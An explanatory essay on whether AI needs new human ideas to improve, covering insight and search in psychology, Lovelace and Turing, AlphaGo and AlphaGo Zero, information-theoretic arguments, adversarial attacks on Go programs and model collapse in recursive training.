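# Creative insight, brute-force search and whether AI needs new human ideas to keep improving

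## Insight, search and the claim that machines need human ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems owe much of what they can do to people. People write the text used to train language models, play the games that a game-playing program imitates, choose the problems and design the systems. Many conclude that AI can only search through or recombine what humans have already produced, and that it will stagnate unless humans keep supplying new ideas. This argument is older than the electronic computer. It depends partly on whether human discovery is itself a kind of search, which psychologists have long disputed.

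The claim that AI needs new human ideas to keep improving has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version is that AI cannot improve beyond what its existing data contain without new human ideas. The moderate version is that it improves more slowly without them, or only in some kinds of task. One clear case of a system going past its data with no new human ideas would refute the strong version. It would not refute the moderate version, which has to be tested with measurements across many tasks because it is about how quickly and in which tasks AI improves.

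"Human ideas" is also too loose a phrase to test. What people supply to an AI system, its human input, comes in four kinds:

- examples, such as text, recorded games and worked solutions;
- problems, meaning the tasks that the system works on;
- judgments of quality, given case by case as ratings or once and for all as a verifier, a procedure that tells whether a candidate answer is right or how good it is;
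- methods for building the system, such as its design and its training procedure.

Researchers can remove one kind of human input and leave the others in place. A program that learns Go without seeing a single human game still plays a game that people invented and runs on a design that people worked out. Any claim that a system learned "without human input" therefore needs to specify which input was removed.

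### Brute-force search and guided search

Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps, each step offers 30 options, and exactly one sequence of choices solves it. Brute-force search tries possibilities one after another with no knowledge of which are promising. There are 30¹⁰ sequences, about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, and a computer that checks a million a second would take almost 19 years to try them all. A guide that ranks the options at each step and keeps the best three leaves 3¹⁰ sequences, or 59,049, which the same computer can check in about six hundredths of a second. In guided search of this kind, learned or built-in knowledge determines which possibilities to try first.

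The guide may discard the needed option as it narrows the search. If it keeps the right option nine times in ten at every step, and its errors are independent, the solution survives all ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A guide learned from ordinary human examples may be most likely to discard the choice that no human would have made, which is one reason its origin matters.

How much a guide can help also depends on the problem. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Gary Cziko, a writer on evolutionary theories of knowledge, gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card. The thief has to go through the 10,000 possible four-digit codes one by one, because a wrong code gives no clue about the right one. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertilizer has a much easier search, because each harvest shows whether to add more or less. Many real problems have several peaks, which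 are solutions better than any similar ones. A searcher who makes only small improvements can get stuck on a low peak, and has to risk a blind jump to find a higher one.

### What psychologists mean by insight

People who say that machines merely search are usually contrasting search with insight, a change in how a problem is represented that makes a solution suddenly reachable. The most famous first-hand account of insight is in *L'Invention Mathématique*, by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. He writes that he had spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that such functions did exist. Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus at Coutances,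 he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

Poincaré said that moments of insight came to him only after days of deliberate and apparently wasted effort, and that he had to verify the ideas afterwards. He also admitted that the feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong.

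The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described something similar in chimpanzees. A caged chimpanzee with a stick could reach a banana outside the cage once it saw the stick as a tool for raking in the fruit. Köhler found that chimpanzees often did this faster when the stick and banana were in view together. He called this reorganisation of what the animal perceives *Einsicht*, or insight. Cziko's chapter *The Development and Functioning of Thought* adds that the word does little to explain the thinking involved, as Köhler himself later admitted.

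Such anecdotes left room for doubt that insight was a distinct process. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, looked for a measurable difference between the two kinds of problem solving. They gave volunteers problems one at a time and, every 15 seconds, had them mark a three-centimetre line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how near the solution felt. Half the problems in the first experiment were multi-step puzzles, such as measuring out an exact amount of water with given containers. The other half were ones that earlier writers had classed as insight problems. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say when they cover half of it (day 59). A second experiment compared insight problems with school algebra.

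People's warmth ratings climbed gradually before they solved algebra problems, but stayed fairly flat before they solved insight problems and then jumped with the answer. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured this difference with a correlation from −1 to 1, which is positive when warmth climbs more steadily on the non-insight problems. It was about 0.25 in the first experiment, with 19 usable participants, and about 0.33 in the second, with 39. The effect is real but moderate, and many individual solutions did not fit the pattern. Students could also predict to some extent which algebra problems they would solve (a correlation of 0.40), but their predictions for insight problems were hardly better than chance (0.08). They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%.

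In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, people who felt they were getting steadily closer to solving an insight problem (rising "warmth") often arrived at a wrong answer.

### Insight as a form of search

Metcalfe and Wiebe suggested defining insight by the pattern of flat ratings followed by a sudden rise. But the ratings record only what solvers notice about their own progress, and an unconscious search would produce the same pattern. So would a search like the bank-card thief's, where every wrong code feels the same until one works. The experiments show that insight feels different from step-by-step work, but not what produces the answer.

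Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, who wrote some of the first AI programs, thought that guided search explained a great deal of human thinking. In Metcalfe and Wiebe's summary of this account, people cannot try every possibility, so they compare the current state of the problem with the goal and make a move that reduces the difference. The Logic Theorist, the trio's theorem-proving program, used this rule, and they expected it to work for algebra and probably for chess. Their account predicts that a solver's feeling of warmth should rise as the differences shrink. This fits the algebra results well but the insight results badly, unless solvers cannot monitor the search when they work on insight problems.

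Poincaré had already proposed an unmonitored search of this sort. He wrote that mathematical "invention is discernment, choice," since anyone can make new combinations of known things and nearly all of them are worthless. He hypothesized that the unconscious mind blindly forms great numbers of combinations, and that only the harmonious ones stir the mathematician's sense of beauty and so reach awareness. He recognized that even the unconscious could not form every possible combination, and tentatively suggested that the earlier conscious work sets only certain elements in motion. In present terms, the conscious work narrows the search and the sense of beauty selects the results.

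Poincaré's view does not fully support either side. He described creation as search and selection, but he also held that no machine, however perfect, could do it. He thought the rules guiding the selection were too delicate to state, and he could not imagine a machine applying rules that nobody could write down. This argument has force against a machine that people program rule by rule, but it may not apply to one that learns to select through training.

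In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from a kind of search he called blind variation and selective retention, in which someone produces candidates without knowing which will work and keeps those that do. A blind search can still be systematic, as when a thief who doesn't know the code to a lock tries every code in order from 0000. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes that he confused "blind" with "random" in earlier work, a mistake that drew much of the criticism the theory received.

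Simonton also gives the theory a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an idea comes to its creator straight away, *u* its eventual usefulness, and *v* how far the creator knew of that usefulness beforehand, each between 0 and 1. Then the idea's creativity for that person is

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*),

and the degree to which it was "sighted", the opposite of blind, is *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*. An unlikely idea (*p* = 0.1) that turns out very useful (*u* = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores about 0.41 for creativity and 0.045 for sightedness. An idea with *p*, *u* and *v* all equal to 1 is perfectly sighted, and its creativity is zero.

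Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg answer that creative people's knowledge directs them to good candidates, so they do not search blindly. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a text in Campbell's tradition, grants that people usually have some idea of what will work, but replies that this knowledge came from earlier trial and error. The reply is hard to refute, which may be a weakness. Cziko considers the charge that the theory is true by definition, since going beyond what one knows must involve not knowing, and defends the theory as a testable claim about how knowledge grows. Simonton's version is more exposed to the charge because his formula defines creativity in a way that implies creative ideas are blind. For machines, the useful points are that a search can be more or less blind and that whatever guides it has its own history.

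### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The best-known statement that machines cannot originate anything dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace translated an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added long notes of her own. The article described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, and it could follow a piece of analysis but not anticipate any new truth. She meant this as a caution against exaggerated hopes for one particular machine. She still expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form it could use would throw new light on the subject.

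Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's objection as one of several to thinking machines. Turing agreed that the evidence available to Lovelace gave no reason to credit the Analytical Engine with originality, but argued that this did not show the engine lacked the capacity for it. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that had that capacity. Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work was more than "the growth of the seed" planted by teaching. Turing also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, reporting that they did so all the time. People expect otherwise, Turing argued, because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Nobody does, so working out the consequences of known facts can produce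 new knowledge.

Turing's most useful contribution to this question is his comparison of minds to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put into one produces, on average, less than one new idea. A few are supercritical, and in these a single idea may grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

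If each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, and *r* is below 1, one idea from outside yields a total of 1/(1 − *r*) ideas, including itself. That is two ideas when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. So a machine could depend on human ideas for every advance and still get a lot from each one, which is close to the moderate version of the claim. Turing did not claim to have settled the matter, and described these passages as "recitations tending to produce belief".

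### Three types of creativity

Much of the current debate uses the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three types of creativity, which Franceschelli and Musolesi apply to language models in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things inside an existing "conceptual space", the range of possibilities that a field's rules or style allow. Transformational creativity changes that space, so that people can think what they could not have thought before.

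Poincaré's story can illustrate all three. His insight on the omnibus step, that two known sets of transformations were the same, was combinational. His work back in Caen was exploratory, because he learned that there were more functions of his type than he had supposed and set about constructing them all. The non-Euclidean geometry he drew on was transformational, because the mathematicians who created it gave up Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. The borders between the three are not sharp, since a combination of distant ideas can change a field, and people may take years to notice that it has.

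### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and three bits for an eighth. This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted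 to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human ratings or some other property, such as correctness. To write, the finished system draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because pretraining rewards only agreement with existing text, most of it written by people, many infer that a language model can only rearrange human ideas.

Lin thinks that the inference from "trained to predict human text" to "limited to human ideas" conflates several things. Models do reproduce some training text word for word, but pretraining gives them a compressed account of which continuations are likely in which contexts, including contexts that never appeared in the training text. Much of the bland "average" voice of chatbots comes from how companies tune the models and sample tokens from them. A deployed system may also run programs, look things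 up and feed the results back into the model, so the model's training alone does not determine what the system can do. These points weaken the inference, but they do not show that anything of value lies beyond human ideas.

### Present positions

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) make the fullest recent case that these systems depend on people. They compare large AI systems with writing, print, libraries and markets, which all let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that humans perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and set new goals, while AI systems summarise and reorganise what humans produce that way. In their view, without innovation there would be nothing worth imitating. The systems also rely on large numbers of paid raters and on users who know what to ask. Because the systems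 are trained to match the usual patterns in their data, they expect them to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations.

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day do what human innovators do, so they are not making the strong version of the claim. They also think that large models might reveal connections across human knowledge that no single person could see. Their point is about what large models are, and Farrell and Shalizi restated it in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to regard such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

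Others put the limit at Boden's third type, transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that systems built on language models already produce valuable, new and surprising results, and cite a formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found by spotting a pattern in simpler cases. They class this as extending a known space. They argue that a model that picks its next action by predicting what is likely will follow a field's existing rules and not break them, and that this holds even for an agent that writes its own tools, because it writes them with the same model. They allow an exception where fine-tuning has pushed a model away from the human pattern. This exception may be important, because reinforcement learning can reward results that no human text contains. They also doubt that anyone can test systematically for transformational creativity, which makes their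 conclusion hard to check. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a 2026 summary of a white paper from Cambridge, likewise traces the difficulty to how developers train present systems, but proposes changes that might overcome it.

Others argue that human novelty is recombination too. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Goedecke argues that people also build new ideas from what they have read and lived through, so being "bounded by training data" cannot be what separates machines from us. Goedecke granted at the time that language models had produced no notable new ideas, in mathematics or elsewhere, but the proofs AI found in 2026 have made that concession out of date. Cziko argues that the results of recombination need not be modest, because a compound can have properties that none of its parts has. Table salt, for example, is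 made from sodium, which reacts violently with water, and chlorine, a poisonous gas.

If this is right, the objection that machines only recombine cannot by itself support the strong version of the claim, since the same description would apply to Poincaré. But it does not follow that machines recombine well. By Poincaré's account, combining is easy and choosing is what matters, so a system could have every element of a discovery in its training data and still never pick out the right pair. It is also unclear who deserves credit when a verifier does the choosing. Goedecke remarks that nobody would call a random number generator clever for "inventing" primes because someone had attached a primality test to it. That comparison is fair for brute-force search, but less so for a system whose guide cuts 30 options to three. In that case, the dispute is over whether the guide came from human examples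 or from the system's own trials.

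## Go programs trained with and without human games

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Players capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Because both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, a computer could in principle find perfect play by following every sequence of moves to its end and working backwards, but there are far too many sequences to do this in practice. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 moves for a typical game, which makes 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, sequences. Chess, with 35 moves per position and games of 80 moves, has about 10¹²³.

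Chess programs looked several moves ahead and then scored the resulting positions with a formula that experts had written and refined. Nobody managed to write a good formula of this kind for Go, and the best Go programs of 2015 played like strong amateurs.

### One move of AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned how to guide its search, whereas chess programs had relied on rules written by people. It used neural networks, which have adjustable parameters, as language models do.

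In the first AlphaGo, the policy network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, by raising the probability of whatever move the human player had made. It learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The value network takes in a position and estimates who will win. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised how those games had ended and did badly on new ones. DeepMind fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that a policy network had played against itself.

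To choose a move, the program runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path down a tree of possible continuations. At every position *s* on the path, it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average result of the simulations that have taken this move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
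- *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves from that position.
- *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

At the end of the path, AlphaGo evaluates the new position with the value network and also plays the game out to the end at high speed with a weaker policy. It averages the two results, then updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it tried most often in the simulations.

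The formula delays a move with a low probability but does not rule it out, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 simulations have passed through an even position and *c* is 1. A natural-looking move with *P* = 0.5 has been tried in 7,999 of them and averages 0, so its total is 0.5 × 100 / 8,000, or about 0.006. A move with *P* = 0.0001 has not been tried, so its total is 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01. The next simulation therefore tries the unlikely move. If the result is 0.3, the move's total rises to about 0.305 and the search keeps returning to it.

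AlphaGo's search was strongly guided. By Silver and colleagues' account, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, which it won 5–0, than IBM's Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. The human examples also helped in a way the team had not planned. The team used self-play to improve a copy of the policy network trained on human games, and the improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Yet the search worked better with the original. The team's explanation is that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

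### Move 37

In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the Korean winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so strange that commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google reported from the program's own data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but that when he saw the move he decided the program was surely creative.

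A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture credits the move to a style free of human tradition and teaching. That description fits AlphaGo's successor better, since the version that played the move was first trained to imitate people. The imitating part of the program would have ranked the move close to the bottom, but look-ahead and the value network outweighed that ranking. Training on human examples therefore did not confine the whole system to human choices.

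AlphaGo also estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win. Low odds alone therefore do not distinguish the machine's moves from a human's.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained without human games. This is closer to an experiment than a single striking move, which is only an anecdote. AlphaGo Zero uses one network to output both the move probabilities *p* and a forecast *v* of the result. The network's parameters start at random, so the program's first games are nonsense.

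For each move of self-play the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Because looking ahead corrects some of the network's first guesses, the search usually arrives at better probabilities, π, than the network began with. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner, *z*, recorded as 1 or −1. Training then changes the parameters to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

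plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is large when the network gives little probability to moves that the search favoured. The network thus learns to guess at once what previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better guesses.

The training loop included two precautions. A new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. The program also mixed random noise into the probabilities for the first move of each search, so that it might try any move. This guarded against the loss of variety that can affect systems trained on their own output.

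The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11. The team rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

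| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

Without looking ahead, the network played almost as well as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui. Search added another 2,130 Elo points, so the result depended on both trained judgment and search.

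The 100–0 score overstates the effect of removing human games, because human engineers had also improved the design. In a separate test, a newer type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same design and learning method. But it used hand-written features as well as human games, so even the 89–11 result does not isolate the effect of the games.

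The most direct comparison is with a second network of the same design that the team trained only to imitate human moves. It predicted professionals' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days and 51.3% for the larger one after 40 days. The imitator was also stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, so predicting human moves better did not make it the better player. The imitator learned from amateur games and did not go on to improve through self-play, so the test compares self-play with imitation alone and provides little evidence about combining them. According to the paper's text, the imitator was also better at predicting who won professional games, but the paper's own table shows a smaller error for the self-taught network (0.177 against 0.207).

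AlphaGo Zero discovered much of what people already knew about Go. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a beginner. By 19 hours, it was playing for territory and influence. During training, it also discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations new to human players. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners meet early on. The overlap suggests that many human ideas about Go reflect the game itself, and that a system that learns differently can also find them.

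In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) generalised the method beyond Go. Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in the same way. Hassabis recalls that it beat Stockfish, then the best specialised chess program, and found interesting new strategies in a game that people had already analysed heavily with computers.

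### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero used no human examples, but people still supplied the other three kinds of human input: the problem, the judgment of quality and the methods. Its designers gave it the complete rules, from which it could determine the legal moves, the position after any sequence of moves, and the winner. They also built in the shape of the board and the fact that the rules apply in the same way when a position is rotated or reflected. They borrowed the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings on a preliminary run.

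The rules of Go are an unusually good verifier because they determine the result of any finished game instantly, without error and with almost no computation. Even so, the designers had to choose the scoring system carefully, because human scoring conventions do not give a clear answer when a game stops before the players have settled the borders. The program therefore trained under the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules.

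Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, thinks true invention would take more, such as creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo Zero explored a space that people had defined. It never proposed a new space and could not choose its own problem, whereas some later language models have generated their own tasks.

Still, this case contradicts the strong version of the claim. The program trained for 40 days without human intervention or human games to recombine, and it ended up stronger than any program trained on human games. The result is consistent with the moderate version, which implies that a machine can manage alone at a task like Go.

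### Whether processing can add information

Information theory offers a mathematical argument that training on self-made data should be futile. Let *W* be something one wants to know, *X* the available data, and *Y* anything computed from *X*, with or without random numbers. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *W*) is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. The data processing inequality states that

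*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*).

The information that *X* and *Y* together give about *W* equals *I*(*X*; *W*) plus whatever *Y* adds once *X* is known. *Y* adds nothing because it comes only from *X*, so the total is *I*(*X*; *W*). The total also equals *I*(*Y*; *W*) plus whatever *X* adds once *Y* is known, which cannot be negative. So *I*(*Y*; *W*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*; *W*).

Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and a million copies, summaries or rewordings of it carry no more. If human text is like the report and the world is like the toss, a model that trains on its own writing seems to gain no information about the world beyond what the human text carried.

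AlphaGo Zero became an expert from a page of rules without breaking this law. The rules already determine the best move *W* in a given position, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would start with no uncertainty about *W*, and both sides of the inequality are zero. The theorem holds, but it does not measure what training provided, which was an answer that a player could find in half a second.

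Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero's rules and learning method are simple to describe, while the trained network holds megabytes of information about chess. Classical theory implies that the network learned next to nothing, since anyone with enough computing power could regenerate it from the short description. The paper attributes this odd conclusion to the assumption of unlimited computation. For an observer with limited computing power, having the description is very different from having the result of thousands of hours of computing.

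Their alternative measure starts from the programs that can predict a set of data within a time limit *T*. Among these, they pick the one that minimises

length of the program + expected bits needed to specify the data with its help.

The first part is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that the observer can learn, and the second is what still looks random. Pure noise has low epiplexity, because no program helps with it. Endless repetition also has low epiplexity, because a very short program is enough to describe it.

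Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off, that updated together. A cell's next state depended only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row. Under rule 15, there was little to learn, and the models learned the pattern almost immediately. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a good deal of structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can produce learnable structure but does not always do so.

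The reply also has limits. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, but this proven rate is far slower than the growth they measure in some natural data.

Extra computing also can't settle facts that the data leave open. For example, more thought about the witness's report won't reveal how the coin landed. A machine needs new observations to learn such facts, although without them it can still work out the unnoticed consequences that Turing wrote about, which can be very valuable in Go or mathematics.

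### What players learned from the programs

Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were already trying AlphaGo's openings in tournaments, including an early invasion of the corner that experts might have thought unwise two years before. The players were not yet winning consistently with these moves, perhaps because they did not know how to follow them up.

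Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, compared 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a strong Go program would have chosen. The quality of human moves rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were more closely associated with good play than before. The timing makes the programs the likely cause, although a historical comparison cannot rule out others. Some of the improvement could come from players memorising the programs' openings.

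Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to people. They searched AlphaZero's chess network for patterns of activity that corresponded to strategic concepts, and kept the concepts that another network could learn and that human games did not already explain well. Four leading grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new positions. Four people are too few to show how large the effect is, but the result is evidence that self-play finds some ideas that people do not yet know but can learn.

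In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says he thinks the main lesson from the programs was a general one, that players could break off any standard sequence at any point if something elsewhere on the board mattered more. Players had expected to copy the programs' patterns.

In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, played a match against KataGo, a free program that also learns by self-play. He lost the first game and won the next two. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and KataGo's settings for handicap games were reduced, so the result does not show that he is as strong as KataGo. In the second game he got through a very complicated corner fight because he had memorised KataGo's answers to it.

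Morse also thinks that Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, and that the program's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one expert's impression, but it reverses the usual view that the machine calculates and the human has the insight.

### Weaknesses and repairs

Self-play trains a program on the positions that self-play produces, and the program can still play badly in others. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't recognize the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The strategy also worked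 against other strong programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

This result counts against the idea that a perfect verifier and enough self-play lead to complete mastery. It is weaker evidence that only people can supply what self-play misses, because people chose to attack KataGo but a machine found the attack by trial and error.

This weakness has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Although KataGo learned from its own games, its supporters still look for positions that it misreads, usually very complicated fights over whether a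 group of stones can survive, so that its developers can train it on them.

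## Models trained repeatedly on their own output

When KataGo trains on its own games, the rules of Go determine who won each one, but a language model training on its own text has no such external check unless someone supplies one. Researchers have trained series of models, each on the output of the one before, and in many of these series quality and variety fall from round to round. This decline, called model collapse, is the main experimental support for the view that recombination stagnates. Whether it happens depends on what happens to the earlier data and whether anything outside the loop selects the output.

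### The simplest case

A simple example of a model trained repeatedly on its own output starts with *n* numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The first round fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Each later round discards the old numbers, draws *n* new ones from the latest fitted curve, and fits again.

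The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It tends to come out slightly too small, because a sample's mean lies closer to that sample than the true mean does. The expected shortfall is exactly one part in *n*, so after *k* rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ × σ².

With *n* = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs keep much more of their variance by chance and raise the average.

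Statisticians usually correct the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance of the corrected chain still goes to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*. The expected variance stays constant because increasingly rare runs have increasingly large variances.

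The centre of the curve also drifts, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a random amount. Both the drift and the loss of variance occur only because each sample is finite. In the uncorrected chain, the variance that the curve loses on average becomes uncertainty about its centre, so the curve's expected variance and the variance of its centre always add up to σ². The chain therefore ends with a model that produces practically one value, which is as unpredictable as a single draw from the original distribution.

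### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a model learns word frequencies from a million words of text and then writes a million words at those frequencies. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, the next model gives a missing word a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it again.

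Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives *k* rounds of training with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). After 100 rounds, that minimum is about 10% for a word that occurred ten times and more than 99.99% for one that occurred a thousand times. They conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large, as they are for language models, which are trained on trillions of tokens. But the proof assumes that each model fits its data almost perfectly and generates words at exactly the frequencies it learned. Deployed models often generate likely tokens more frequently than that, which removes rare ones faster than chance would.

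Models trained repeatedly on their own output lose unlikely outputs first. This is a problem for anyone hoping to get new ideas from them, because in Simonton's formula an idea can be highly creative only if it was unlikely to occur to its creator.

### The experiment that named the problem

The standard reference is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It distinguishes early collapse, when a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, when its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Besides the sampling error described above, collapse can result from a model too simple to represent the data or a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit. These three kinds of error can compound over generations.

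Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They continued for nine generations beyond the first model, which was trained on real text, and ran the whole chain five times.

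The experiment used perplexity to measure the result. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the model's average penalty per token, in bits. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia test text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. In the chains that kept no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The later models still scored well below 115, so they had learned a good part of the task.

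In another condition, each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original text, and the researchers trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Performance declined only slightly.

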